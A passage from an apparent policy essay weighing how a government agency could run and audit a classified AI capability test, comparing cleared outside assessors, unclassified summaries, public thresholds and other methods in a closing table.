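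The agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud services. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria, based on what organisations do, for the trusted partners who get models early. Hospitals and banks could then see whether they might qualify, without learning anything about the test.

It isn't entirely clear what the assessors would assess. The Federation calls them assessors of "evaluation standards", but places them between the developers and the agencies, which suggests they would examine individual models. The difference matters because a centre that only ran the NSA's tasks on each model would repeat any mistakes in the answer key, while one that solved a sample of the tasks independently could find them.

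The Federation accepts that this would take more time and money, but thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The extra time needn't be a serious problem, because the assessors could audit the tasks before any model arrived and use the 30-day review only to check how the NSA had run the test and scored the answers.

A stronger objection is that the centres are independent of the AI companies but not of the government. The Federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays them for other work. This would give them a reason to soften their criticism. If their report were classified, the public would know only that an assessment had taken place.

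NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between AI companies and the assessors they hire, along with possible conflicts of interest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR it was "very difficult" to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of a test. Clearances don't help with that, because a cleared assessor could confirm that all 200 answers were right and still not know whether the model could break into a real company.

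An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a new research centre for the Commerce Department that could compete with industry for staff. As a civilian body, the centre would be more independent of the NSA, but the government would have to build it first, and its staff would need clearances to see classified tasks.

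### What an agency could tell the public

Even if a test and its audits are classified, an agency can publish a short unclassified summary, but the executive order doesn't require one. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order doesn't call for unclassified reports to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

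A useful summary would give the test's purpose, the number of models assessed and the error rate. For the invented test, it might state that the tasks measure whether a model can break into an undefended office network, and that the agency assessed 14 models in the past year and found that five were covered. It might add that outside assessors checked 30 of the 200 tasks and found one faulty, and that the decision changed for one of the ten models the agency retested.

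None of this would help an attacker, but readers could learn a lot from it. One faulty task in 30 is about 3%, but the sample is so small that the true share could be as high as about one in six. That would give a member of Congress good reason to ask for a bigger audit. The retests would show how often chance determines whether a model gets a review. The number of models would show how widely the agency uses the test, which is now hard to tell. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part.

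Because there are so few leading developers, companies could infer more from the published numbers than the agency intended. If only two companies had a model under review in a quarter and the agency reported that one was covered, each company could work out the other's result. Publishing once a year would reduce this risk. The bigger problem is that an agency writing about its own test can leave out bad news. Government Accountability Office auditors could compare the summary with the classified records, if Congress gave them that job and they had the clearances.

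A summary also wouldn't tell a developer whether its model is likely to be covered. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests publishing a threshold for computing power or capability, so developers know when to expect a review, and keeping the detailed test methods classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key length or computer performance at which the rules applied, so companies knew their obligations without knowing how officials made their assessments.

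But developers could aim just below a published threshold. Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained on the right material might be better at hacking than a large one. An agency could partly solve both problems by setting the public threshold low, using it only to choose which models to test, and then using a secret test to decide which of those are covered. Some developers would have to submit harmless models, but they would at least know that they had to submit them.

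The table compares these methods on four problems.

| Method | Contamination | Hazardous content | Undetected errors | Unaccountable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden content, published design | Helps until the questions leak | Keeps it private | Can expose a badly aimed test, but not a wrong answer key | No help if the threshold stays hidden |
| Double-blind test | Helps, though the pilot required trust in Google | Keeps it private, even from the developer | Makes them harder to find | Can apply a secret threshold, but not justify it |
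| Commitment | No help | Reveals nothing until the evaluator opens it | Shows changes, not mistakes | Shows later whether the number moved |
| Sealed exam with later release | Helps for one round | Unsafe for most dangerous biology | Outsiders can find them, but only afterwards | Helps if the published rules include it |
| Regularly replaced questions | Helps if each set is new | Unsafe if the old sets become public | Outsiders can check old sets, but new ones may have new errors | No help |
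| Cleared outside assessors | Little help | Keeps it within a small group | The best chance for a test that must stay secret | Experts can challenge it, but perhaps only in private |
| Unclassified summary | No help | Little risk | Reports how common they are, if someone has looked | Shows how often models reach it |
| Public threshold, secret tasks | No help | Keeps it private | No help | Solves most of the problem, but makes gaming easier |
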